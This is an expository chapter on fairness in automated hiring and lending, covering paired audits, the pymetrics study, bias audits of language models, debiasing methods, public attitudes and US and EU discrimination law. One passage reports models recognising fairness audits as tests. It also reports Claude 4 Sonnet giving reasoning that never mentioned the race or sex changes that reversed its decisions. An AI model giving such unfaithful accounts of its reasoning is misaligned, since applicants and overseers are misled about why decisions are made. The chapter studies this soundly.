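Outsiders testing a hiring tool for fairness rarely have internal files like those Amsterdam's officials could use to test Smart Check, so many use a paired audit. They submit two copies of an application that differ only in the name or some other sign of the applicant's group, and compare the decisions. In 2004 two economists used this method on employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names got about 50 percent more callbacks than comparable ones with distinctively Black names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

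A paired audit tests the simplest case of individual fairness, that two people with identical qualifications should get the same decision. It is a weaker test than counterfactual fairness, because the auditor doesn't adjust for how group membership has already affected the rest of the file. The lender in the running example would pass if its model never used names, even though it refuses good borrowers in B three times as often as those in A. The auditor also can't compare error rates or tell whether the tool picks good candidates, because nobody knows how a fictitious applicant would have done in the job.

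### One vendor for many employers

Some hiring tools don't use applicants' names, so an auditor can't test them by changing the name. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each employer, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and the rest were unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

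In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a Stanford-led study, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications went to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Unlike earlier researchers, they could see what deployed software decided about the same person at different employers.

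Overall, the recommendations look fairly even. The models recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's rate is a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate for Black applicants was 90 percent of the rate for White applicants, which is above that threshold.

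But employers hire for particular jobs, and an average over many jobs can hide large gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the university's own summary, illustrates this with warehouse and finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each. If the tool recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance job, it recommends 110 people from each group overall. Yet it recommends Black applicants for the finance job only two thirds as often as White applicants. The researchers applied the rule to each position separately.

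| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that failed the rule for this group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most successful group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford's summary reports the second-row figures as shares of applicants, which understates how many people these positions affected. The true numbers are probably higher still, because only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race and the researchers left out positions where too few did.

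Pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from each model, and the games don't reveal anyone's race. The choice of target variable may be part of the explanation, because a model that looks for people who play like the current staff could favour the groups the employer already hires. The study did not test this. It also had no data on how well people later did their jobs, so it can't show whether the models made more mistakes about one group, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

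Some applicants were rejected everywhere they applied, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4 percent got none. If every position had the average rejection rate in these data, 42 percent, and each decision were independent, the shares would be about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. These estimates are only a rough guide because rejection rates vary by position. The researchers also calculated a baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share exceeded it for every number of applications.

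One likely reason is that pymetrics kept a person's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. Also, 42 of the models served more than one company, so someone rejected by one of these models at one company would get the same score from it at another.

The data only partly support the worry about arbitrary exclusion that Deborah Hellman and Kathleen Creel, one of the study's lead authors, had raised earlier. Applicants were rejected repeatedly more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent, but this doesn't show that the rejections were arbitrary. Rejecting someone who would do badly in all ten jobs isn't arbitrary, and the researchers had no separate measure of applicants' abilities to identify such cases.

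They compared their results with a field experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, employers rejected the same applicants no more often than they would have if each had decided independently. This is weaker evidence against shared software than it looks, because Kline's team designed its applicants to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every employer to turn down.

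A simulation provides better evidence. Pymetrics scored 939 of the real applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so even by the vendor's own standard, nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every job. But when the researchers simulated applications only to jobs that overlapped with a person's actual choices, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Some people therefore have to apply for many more jobs because employers share a vendor. These people may belong to any group, so comparing groups would not identify them.

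### Language models that read résumés

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a whole résumé, so auditors can again test for bias by changing the name on it. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked a model to decide hypothetical cases about jobs, credit and similar matters. The model tended to favour women and minorities, but simply telling it not to let race or sex influence the decision removed most of the difference, as Karvonen and Marks recount in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025).

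A year later, the University of Washington (2024) reported a bias in the other direction. Its researchers put names associated with Black and White men and women on more than 550 real résumés, and three models favoured the White-associated names 85 percent of the time. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report in their summary of the work, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, that Black men were at a particular disadvantage. The models turned résumés into embeddings, which an employer can use to search for those that best match a job, rather than answering questions as a chatbot does.

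Karvonen and Marks tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when the task looks more like real hiring. They used three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four whose internal workings researchers can inspect. With a short prompt and an anti-bias instruction, the models treated Black and White applicants almost identically. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the three commercial models recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White applicants with the same résumés. For one model from the French company Mistral, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions tested, was 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black applicants over White ones and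 women over men.

Nobody has explained this gap well. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity caused it, but removing them made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The written reasoning did not help identify the problem. In 63 cases, changing the applicant's apparent race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who gave a rejected applicant such reasons would be giving her a false explanation, as Earnest's staff allegedly did.

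### Why audits point in different directions

Findings differ partly because researchers have tested different models. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 matched pairs of applicants and asked for a yes or no. GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered yes for White names 2.1 percentage points more often than for Black names, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points Kline's team found within employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women. The older pattern comes from a single model, so it is weak evidence about other models released in 2023.

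These gaps are smaller than the share of decisions that depended on the name. A small Llama model from Meta gave different answers for 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. It favoured the Black applicant in about 2,200 of those pairs and the White applicant in about 1,500, a gap of only 3 percentage points across all pairs. A test of equal average treatment measures only that gap. Individual fairness is a stricter standard, and all 3,643 pairs violate it.

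The newest models in these audits showed almost no difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points. These results are encouraging, but the researchers used only 12 basic applications in each field, with short prompts and mostly without letting the models reason first. Karvonen and Marks also found hardly any bias when they used short prompts.

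The form of the question may also matter. *FairFund-Bench*, a 2026 test that has models allocate charitable aid, found that they rated Black applicants slightly higher when judging appeals one at a time, but placed Asian applicants slightly lower when ranking appeals side by side. It also reports that its overall score understates the disparities that appear when the prompt disguises the test. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal between rating and ranking in their three fields. When they reran the original charity appeals on their own five models, the results leaned the same way as the original ones, though chance could account for them.

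They also found a flaw in the most obvious kind of ranking audit, which compares identical applications under names from different racial groups. Given four such applications, the models always declared a tie, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore mixed applications of different quality, which made the purpose much harder to spot. In those rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's position by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race or sex that they measured.

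A model can also favour different groups on different measures. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 3 percent on average, although many models from the same years favour women in yes-or-no audits. The male versions described the applicant with adjectives such as "decisive", and the female versions with adjectives such as "empathetic". When the researchers kept the wording the same, they still detected higher estimates for a male name, title and pronouns in some of the models. In those models, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives explained the rest.

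The wording of a job advertisement can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in advertisements. When the wording hinted at excluding people, models playing Black job seekers gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8 out of 10 for both women and men. These ratings simulate job seekers' reactions and don't measure whom the models would hire.

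Tests that only compare names with each other miss some effects. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also included a copy of each résumé with no name. One Gemini model marked down an underqualified résumé when it had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White applicant.

Equal results are also of little use if the tool chooses candidates poorly. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models could not consistently choose the better qualified of two candidates. A model that ignored qualifications could pass every paired audit described here while unfairly rejecting good applicants from every group.

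### Outputs that are not decisions

When an employer asks a model for a yes or no, an auditor can count the decisions, but most uses of language models don't produce a decision. Suppose an applicant in group B asks a chatbot how to improve her loan application. Over twenty messages, it may suggest paying off a card, ask about her income and redraft a letter. The group criteria need a decision D, and most also need an outcome Y, such as repayment. The chatbot doesn't approve or refuse the loan, and nobody records whether its advice was good. An auditor could check whether people in A and B get equally long or equally encouraging answers, which resembles demographic parity, but could not calculate a true positive rate.

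Even when two groups get measurably different text, it may be unclear what equality would require. Keita and colleagues also had the models write short recommendations. Those for women used more words about warmth and fewer about agency, mostly because the models repeated adjectives from the résumés. Removing the difference would make the recommendations less faithful to what the applicants had written. Similarly, Anthis, Lum and colleagues point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that people disagree about whether image results for "CEO" should show equal numbers of women and men or reflect who runs companies.

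Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose language model can meet the formal fairness criteria in all its uses. One reason is that developers can't simply delete protected attributes from training text. If a story says that Alice had an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal, deleting her origin removes the explanation. Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, so a model with no information about sex would be worse at medicine.

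Even when a rule is used for a single purpose, it can satisfy demographic parity in one population and violate it in another. Suppose half of group A and half of group B have good credit files in one city, while in another city 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B do. A rule that approves everyone with a good file approves both groups at the same rate in the first city, but in the second it approves A at a rate 20 percentage points higher than B. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves a general version of this for attempts to make data fair in advance. Designers can't guarantee equal approval rates if they don't know the population on which others will use the data.

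Tools that are each fair on their own can also be unfair when combined. Suppose an employer uses two tools, each of which passes half of group A and half of group B, and interviews only people who pass both. If the tools pass the same half of A but opposite halves of B, half of A gets an interview and nobody in B does.

"Impossibility" is a little strong for this argument, which Anthis and colleagues say they did not develop mathematically. The argument is a good reason to distrust any certificate of a model's fairness that doesn't specify a use, but an employer can still test one use. A company that shortlists candidates for one job with a fixed prompt can count its decisions and, a year later, compare them with how its new employees are doing, though not with how the rejected applicants would have done.

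### When groups should be treated differently

Paired audits are based on the assumption that the same treatment is the right treatment, and *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where it isn't. Suppose a shop bans headwear for staff. American law generally requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion, so the shop may forbid an applicant to wear a baseball cap but generally not a hijab. A model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong, but an audit that only swapped one for the other would count the correct answer as bias.

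Their test contains 16,000 questions. Half require distinguishing between groups, and half require treating them the same. Models get two scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of 1,000 questions that require a distinction, but also draws distinctions in 300 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6. Its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 300), or 0.67. This second score falls if the model distinguishes between groups indiscriminately.

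GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these tests. A model could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 earlier tests the researchers reviewed by never distinguishing between groups, which makes the gap less surprising. More capable models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but no better at recognising differences that mattered.

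Half of the questions are about values, and some of the official answers are contentious. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. An opponent of affirmative action would reject the official answer, and a model's low score on such questions would show a disagreement about values rather than a failure. Wang and colleagues accept this and suggest that people use only the parts of the test whose values they share.

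### What corrections achieve

Anti-bias instructions are the easiest remedy to apply but the least reliable. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, such instructions brought racial gaps close to zero in a simple setting, but with realistic details added, some combinations of model, prompt and instruction left gaps of up to 15 points. Instructions can also make models worse at recognizing real differences between groups. Wang and colleagues tried four anti-bias prompts on three of the larger models, and nearly every one lowered difference awareness. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it once the prompt told it to be unbiased.

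Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, got better results by having the model first decide whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently, and only then answer. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four sets of value questions from the earlier test. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. But correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer, and sometimes made it worse.

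Gao and colleagues attribute the change since GPT-3.5 to the later stages of training, in which companies adjust how a model behaves. The evidence for this is indirect, because they compared finished products that differ in many ways and did not test any model before and after a particular kind of training. Among the OpenAI models they tested, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and to no clear difference in 2026. That pattern would fit an initial overcorrection that was later reduced.

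Karvonen and Marks instead changed the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the difference as a direction, u, that represents race. They then adjusted the model's internal state v at every layer and every word:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u measures how far the state lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about Black applicants average 2 on this scale and texts about White applicants average 6, the edit moves every application to 4 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers made the same edit for sex.

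The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most settings and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the résumé had no racially distinctive name but mentioned a historically Black college, where deleting names would not have helped. However, the edit lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge. Two models lost less than half a point, while the worst affected fell from 73.2 to 69.5 percent.

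Removing information about race could make a model worse at questions like the one about the hijab, so an employer would want to switch the edit on for screening résumés and off for legal advice. The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that rents a closed model over the internet would have to ask the company that runs it to make the change.

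## What people judge fair and what the law requires

If fairness depends partly on a society's norms, we need to know what those norms are. An employer that edits race out of a hiring model, for example, assumes that people would think this fair. Researchers have been asking people about such judgments for years. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. Twenty-three of the studies took place in the United States and only one each in South Korea and China, so the review mostly describes Western opinion.

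### What people think of the formal criteria

People broadly agree about which facts a model should use. They want features that are relevant and reliable, and they dislike the use of race and sex. But in one study of pretrial risk scores, support for using race and sex rose substantially once participants learned that doing so could improve outcomes for minorities.

People agree much less about the group criteria. In an experiment on predicting crime and skin cancer, demographic parity best matched most participants' choices. In a study of criminal justice, people preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. A study of child maltreatment screening, cited by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, found a preference for equalized odds. These findings may conflict less than they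 seem, because the researchers offered different options. Someone who prefers equal false positive rates to equal accuracy might prefer a third criterion to both.

In two loan studies reviewed by Starke and colleagues, participants judged how to divide money among applicants with different repayment rates. They thought it fairest to divide it in proportion to those rates, rather than equally or by giving everything to the applicant with the highest rate. With $50,000 to lend, an applicant with an 80 percent repayment rate would get $40,000 and one with a 20 percent rate would get $10,000. This is Broome's rule for divisible goods, with each applicant's chance of repayment as the strength of their claim. The second borrower would probably default, and the lender in the running example would lose money on that loan, so people might answer differently if they had to consider those consequences.

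People may also misunderstand the criteria they are judging. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained demographic parity to 147 Americans as a rule for hiring or giving awards, then asked nine questions about it. One question was whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants, which it does not. Participants got 6.2 answers right on average. Those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0, while those who agreed with it averaged 5.5.

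A second survey, of 349 people, added equal opportunity and equalized odds. Participants found equal opportunity hardest to understand when the researchers described it in terms of qualified people who get no offer, which is the complaint of the good borrowers in B. People who understood a rule better again liked it slightly less, but the correlation was only 0.11, so understanding accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in liking. The surveys therefore don't show that explaining a criterion turns people against it, though they do suggest that some of the approval comes from people who haven't noticed the rule's drawbacks.

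### Accepting unequal results

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people still want equal results when the groups differ to begin with. Participants considered a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In a typical question, a model trained only on race A was 88 percent accurate and one trained only on race B was 78 percent accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7. One was 88 percent accurate for both races, another was 83 percent accurate for both, and the third kept the original gap.

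When the separate models did equally well, participants preferred the final systems that treated the races equally. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. Its lead was statistically clear over the system with 83 percent for both races, but less certain over the one with 88 percent.

Even a small preference for 88 and 78 percent over 88 percent for both races is odd, because the equal system is better for race B and no worse for race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models' results as a reference point. Some participants may also have doubted that 88 percent for both races was possible, or suspected that a developer had forced the numbers to match.

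The amount of training data also affected the answers. When race A had more data and better results, participants showed no clear preference among the three systems. When race A had more data but worse results, they more clearly favoured keeping the gap. They seem to have been readier to accept a difference when a shortage of data couldn't explain it.

However, the study is weak evidence about the public. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups. They kept 85 of the 380 people who started the survey, and most of those 85 rated their own knowledge of machine learning as above average. The researchers also showed participants differences in accuracy rather than base rates, so we can't tell from the results whether people would accept the lender approving fewer people in B because fewer of them would repay.

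### Differences between countries and between people

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people value fairness compared with other principles. Its 829 participants were from the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined receiving medical care, a bank loan or an education with the help of AI, and chose between two systems 11 times. Each system had four features drawn from a list of 11 principles. The fairness feature described the system as designed to be fair, prevent bias and allow appeals.

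Fairness ranked second overall, after privacy and just ahead of transparency, but first for bank loans. These preferences were mild. By the study's estimates, about 54 percent of people would choose a system that promised fairness over an otherwise identical one that promised solidarity, the least valued principle.

Participants in China gave fairness less weight than the sample as a whole, but they also gave less weight to most of the other principles, and fairness still ranked first among their priorities. The researchers also grouped participants by their pattern of choices. The largest group, 47 percent of the sample, was almost indifferent to every principle except responsibility, which included developers accepting legal liability for malfunctions. Chinese participants were more likely to belong to this group, so the national difference may partly reflect how many people in each country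 cared about any of the principles. The study also can't show whether people in different countries mean the same thing by fairness, because everyone saw the same short description.

Evidence from poorer countries is scarcer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports preliminary results from participants in Bangladesh, mainly university students. Their judgments depended on how harmful a decision seemed, their own identity and how transparent the system was. Western studies have found similar influences, but a sample made up mainly of students can't show what Bangladeshis in general consider fair.

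People's judgements of fairness also depend on the type of decision. In one study reviewed by Starke and colleagues, 54 percent of respondents expected artificial intelligence to make fairer decisions than a human, and 33 percent expected the human to be fairer. Other studies found that people trusted humans more in criminal justice and hiring, mainly because they thought an algorithm would ignore context. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) likewise reports that people find automated hiring and work evaluation dehumanising. Judgements also depend on who the human decision-makers are. In an American experiment on policing, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when they felt that the human decision-makers did not represent their group.

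People also tend to think a system is fairer when it decides in their favour. One study found this effect among less educated participants but not among more educated ones. A bank that surveyed only its borrowers would therefore overestimate how fair applicants think its system is, and one that surveyed only rejected applicants would probably underestimate it.

People disagree most sharply over whether algorithms should favour groups that have suffered discrimination. Lima and colleagues divided 1,193 Americans between two experiments, one on hiring and one on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that treated similar people alike regardless of group, one that favoured historically marginalised groups, or one that favoured historically privileged groups. A control group learned nothing about how the algorithm treated groups. Participants of every political leaning, race and gender approved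 of equal treatment and, on the whole, condemned favouring the privileged.

In the hiring experiment, liberals rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, opinion divided by race rather than politics, and non-White participants rated that kind of algorithm much more favourably than White participants did. Reading about past discrimination beforehand made no detectable difference. Participants may have disagreed partly about facts, because they also differed over who had been marginalised. In the bail experiment, White participants were less likely to name racial minorities as marginalised.

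### Whether a majority can settle the question

About two thirds of these participants were White. If all the participants had voted on the bail algorithm that favoured marginalised groups, it would probably have lost, even though those most likely to belong to these groups liked it. The average rating would hide this division. The division doesn't show that the minority was right, since people on either side may have been judging by their own interests. A count of opinions also doesn't show whether people would keep their views in someone else's position, which is the question in role reversal and what the veil-of-ignorance experiments tried to simulate.

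Even when almost everyone agrees, a minority's complaint can go unanswered. The lender in the running example treats everyone with the same score alike, so it fits the description of equal treatment that nearly all participants approved. They might have judged it differently if they had known how much more often it refuses good borrowers in B, or they might have accepted the gap, as many people in the cancer study did.

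*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a fair system must both pass formal checks and seem fair to the people it judges, because criteria such as demographic parity leave out respectful treatment, adequate explanations and the right to contest a decision. These omissions are a good reason to ask loan applicants what they think of a lender's system. But if the system strictly had to seem fair to them, refused applicants could veto any lender's system by calling it unfair.

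Surveys are useful for discovering what people expect and which complaints a developer has overlooked. For example, they can show that applicants want a way to appeal. But a rule's popularity doesn't invalidate the complaint of someone it treats badly. Anti-discrimination law gives that person some protection, because she can enforce it even against a company that most of its customers consider fair. However, majorities elect the legislators who write these laws and can weaken them.

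### Two kinds of discrimination in American law

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, such as when a lender refuses a woman a loan because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification. It requires no proof of intent, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes. This matters for software because a training procedure has no intentions.

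The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than White ones, and the company couldn't show that they measured the ability to do the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into federal employment law in 1991. Under that law, an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an alternative that would have served it as well with less disparity.

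Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rough test for the first step, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as a warning sign. The rule is for hiring, but the calculation also works for loans. The lender approves 33.3 percent of B and 66.7 percent of A, and

33.3 / 66.7 = 0.5,

which is far below 0.8. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve 40 percent of B and 60 percent of A, for a ratio of 0.67, so it would fail as well. Failing the rule therefore can't by itself prove that a lender made avoidable mistakes.

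Passing does not guarantee fairness either. If a lender approved 98 percent of A and 92 percent of B, the ratio would be 0.94, but the lender would refuse people in B four times as often. The ratio looks reassuring because it compares approvals rather than refusals. The rule also allows levelling down. The original lender could reach 0.8 by approving 60 more people in B who score 0.2, at a loss of 72G, or by refusing 75 people in A who score 0.8, at a profit of 45G.

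The lender could not legally reach the ratio by setting a lower threshold for one race, the most direct method, because that would be disparate treatment. Since 1991, federal employment law has also expressly forbidden employers to use different test cut-offs by race or sex. Many technical methods for equalising error rates rely on a separate threshold for each group, so these rules are a serious obstacle to them. Lima and colleagues think the algorithm favouring marginalised groups in their experiments would probably be illegal in the United States.

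A company has more freedom to change the features a model uses for everyone. Switching to the rent-payment model described earlier would not reduce the lender's profit, but it would raise the ratio only from 0.5 to 0.58 if the number of defaults in each group stayed the same.

### The retreat from disparate impact

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. It directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. According to the order, the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes and pushes companies to balance their decisions by race to avoid being sued. The order can't repeal the employment statute, so applicants can still bring their own cases.

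The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending but doesn't expressly mention disparate impact, where a neutral practice has unequal effects. The regulation that implements the Act recognised disparate impact claims until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed them in a rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective from July 21. Federal housing law still allows these claims under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, and several states allow them under their own laws. An applicant disadvantaged by a neutral model may therefore have a federal claim over a mortgage but not over a student loan.

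When the Bureau proposed the change in November 2025, it argued that Congress had used language about effects in other civil rights laws but not in this one. Defenders of the old rule could point to the regulation's commentary, which for decades had said that the Act's legislative history showed Congress wanted the *Griggs* test to apply to lenders. So the legal dispute is partly about whether to give more weight to the statute's words or to its legislative history.

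Critics of disparate impact are right that, in the running example, a lender worried about its ratio might refuse good borrowers in A or quietly choose features for their effect on that ratio. But the doctrine never required equal approval rates, and it gave lenders a useful incentive to look for better information. Without that incentive, a lender has little legal reason to find out whether rent payments predict repayment as well as college default rates do.

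The new federal rule still forbids intentional discrimination, including deliberately using a neutral feature to exclude a group, but it will rarely apply when a training procedure selected the feature.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched American case about automated hiring relies on disparate impact. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replies that it only supplies software and that employers decide whom to reject. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the court found it plausible in an early ruling that employers had delegated part of their traditional role to Workday, which could make the company their agent.

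In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join in a collective action. She reasoned that their claims all raised the question of whether the system had a disparate impact on them, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but neither covers California, and Lin ruled for the applicants.

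On June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed as well. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports her holding that a vendor acting for an employer can be directly liable for its own part in a decision, whether or not the employer is liable. She also allowed an applicant to argue that the tools picked up signs of illness such as medical leave. But she dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. In the latest ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on July 6, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision on age claims.

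No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject wider class claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. Workday also says that the plaintiffs who gave statements had applied to roughly 600 employers, that only 112 of these had switched on a disputed feature, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the others. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

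Two of Workday's points show how hard these claims are to prove. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and without ages nobody can compare selection rates between age groups. Workday also says a court would have to examine each job separately. Combining jobs could hide discrimination, as the pymetrics study showed, but separating them could leave too few applicants for each job to prove anything, and few people could afford to sue over a single rejection.

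### European law and the choice of measure

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Lima and colleagues note that direct discrimination depends on the grounds for a decision, so it may cover algorithms that an American court would excuse for lack of intent. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. European law is also more permissive of measures that favour disadvantaged groups.

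The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also guard against training it on its own biased outputs. The Act lets developers process sensitive data such as race when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This partly addresses the problem in the Workday case, where nobody can test for a disparity because the relevant attribute is missing.

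The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The ban on certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring, has applied since February 2, 2025.

The Act requires developers to look for bias but doesn't tell them which fairness criterion to use. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that the choice has legal consequences. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduced the recorded outcomes would always satisfy it. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are bias preserving, because a lender with perfect predictions would pass both, whatever caused the difference in repayment between groups A and B. Demographic parity is "bias transforming",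 because the same lender would fail it and someone would have to decide whether the gap was acceptable.

Wachter and colleagues argue that European equality law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to stop new discrimination, so a company that uses a bias-preserving measure should have to justify leaving those conditions in place. This is persuasive when the recorded outcome is itself suspect, as with past hiring decisions or arrests, but less so for loans, where extra approvals can harm the borrowers. Under their argument, though, a lender could still use repayment if it explained why the inequality behind the repayment figures should count against the applicant.

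They recommend comparing how often each group gets the favourable decision among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income. The result depends on which respects count as legitimate. If the lender may compare only people with the same credit score, it will find no disparity, because it uses one threshold for everyone. If it has to compare people with the same income, a gap may reappear, and a court would have to decide whether the other factors in the score justify it.
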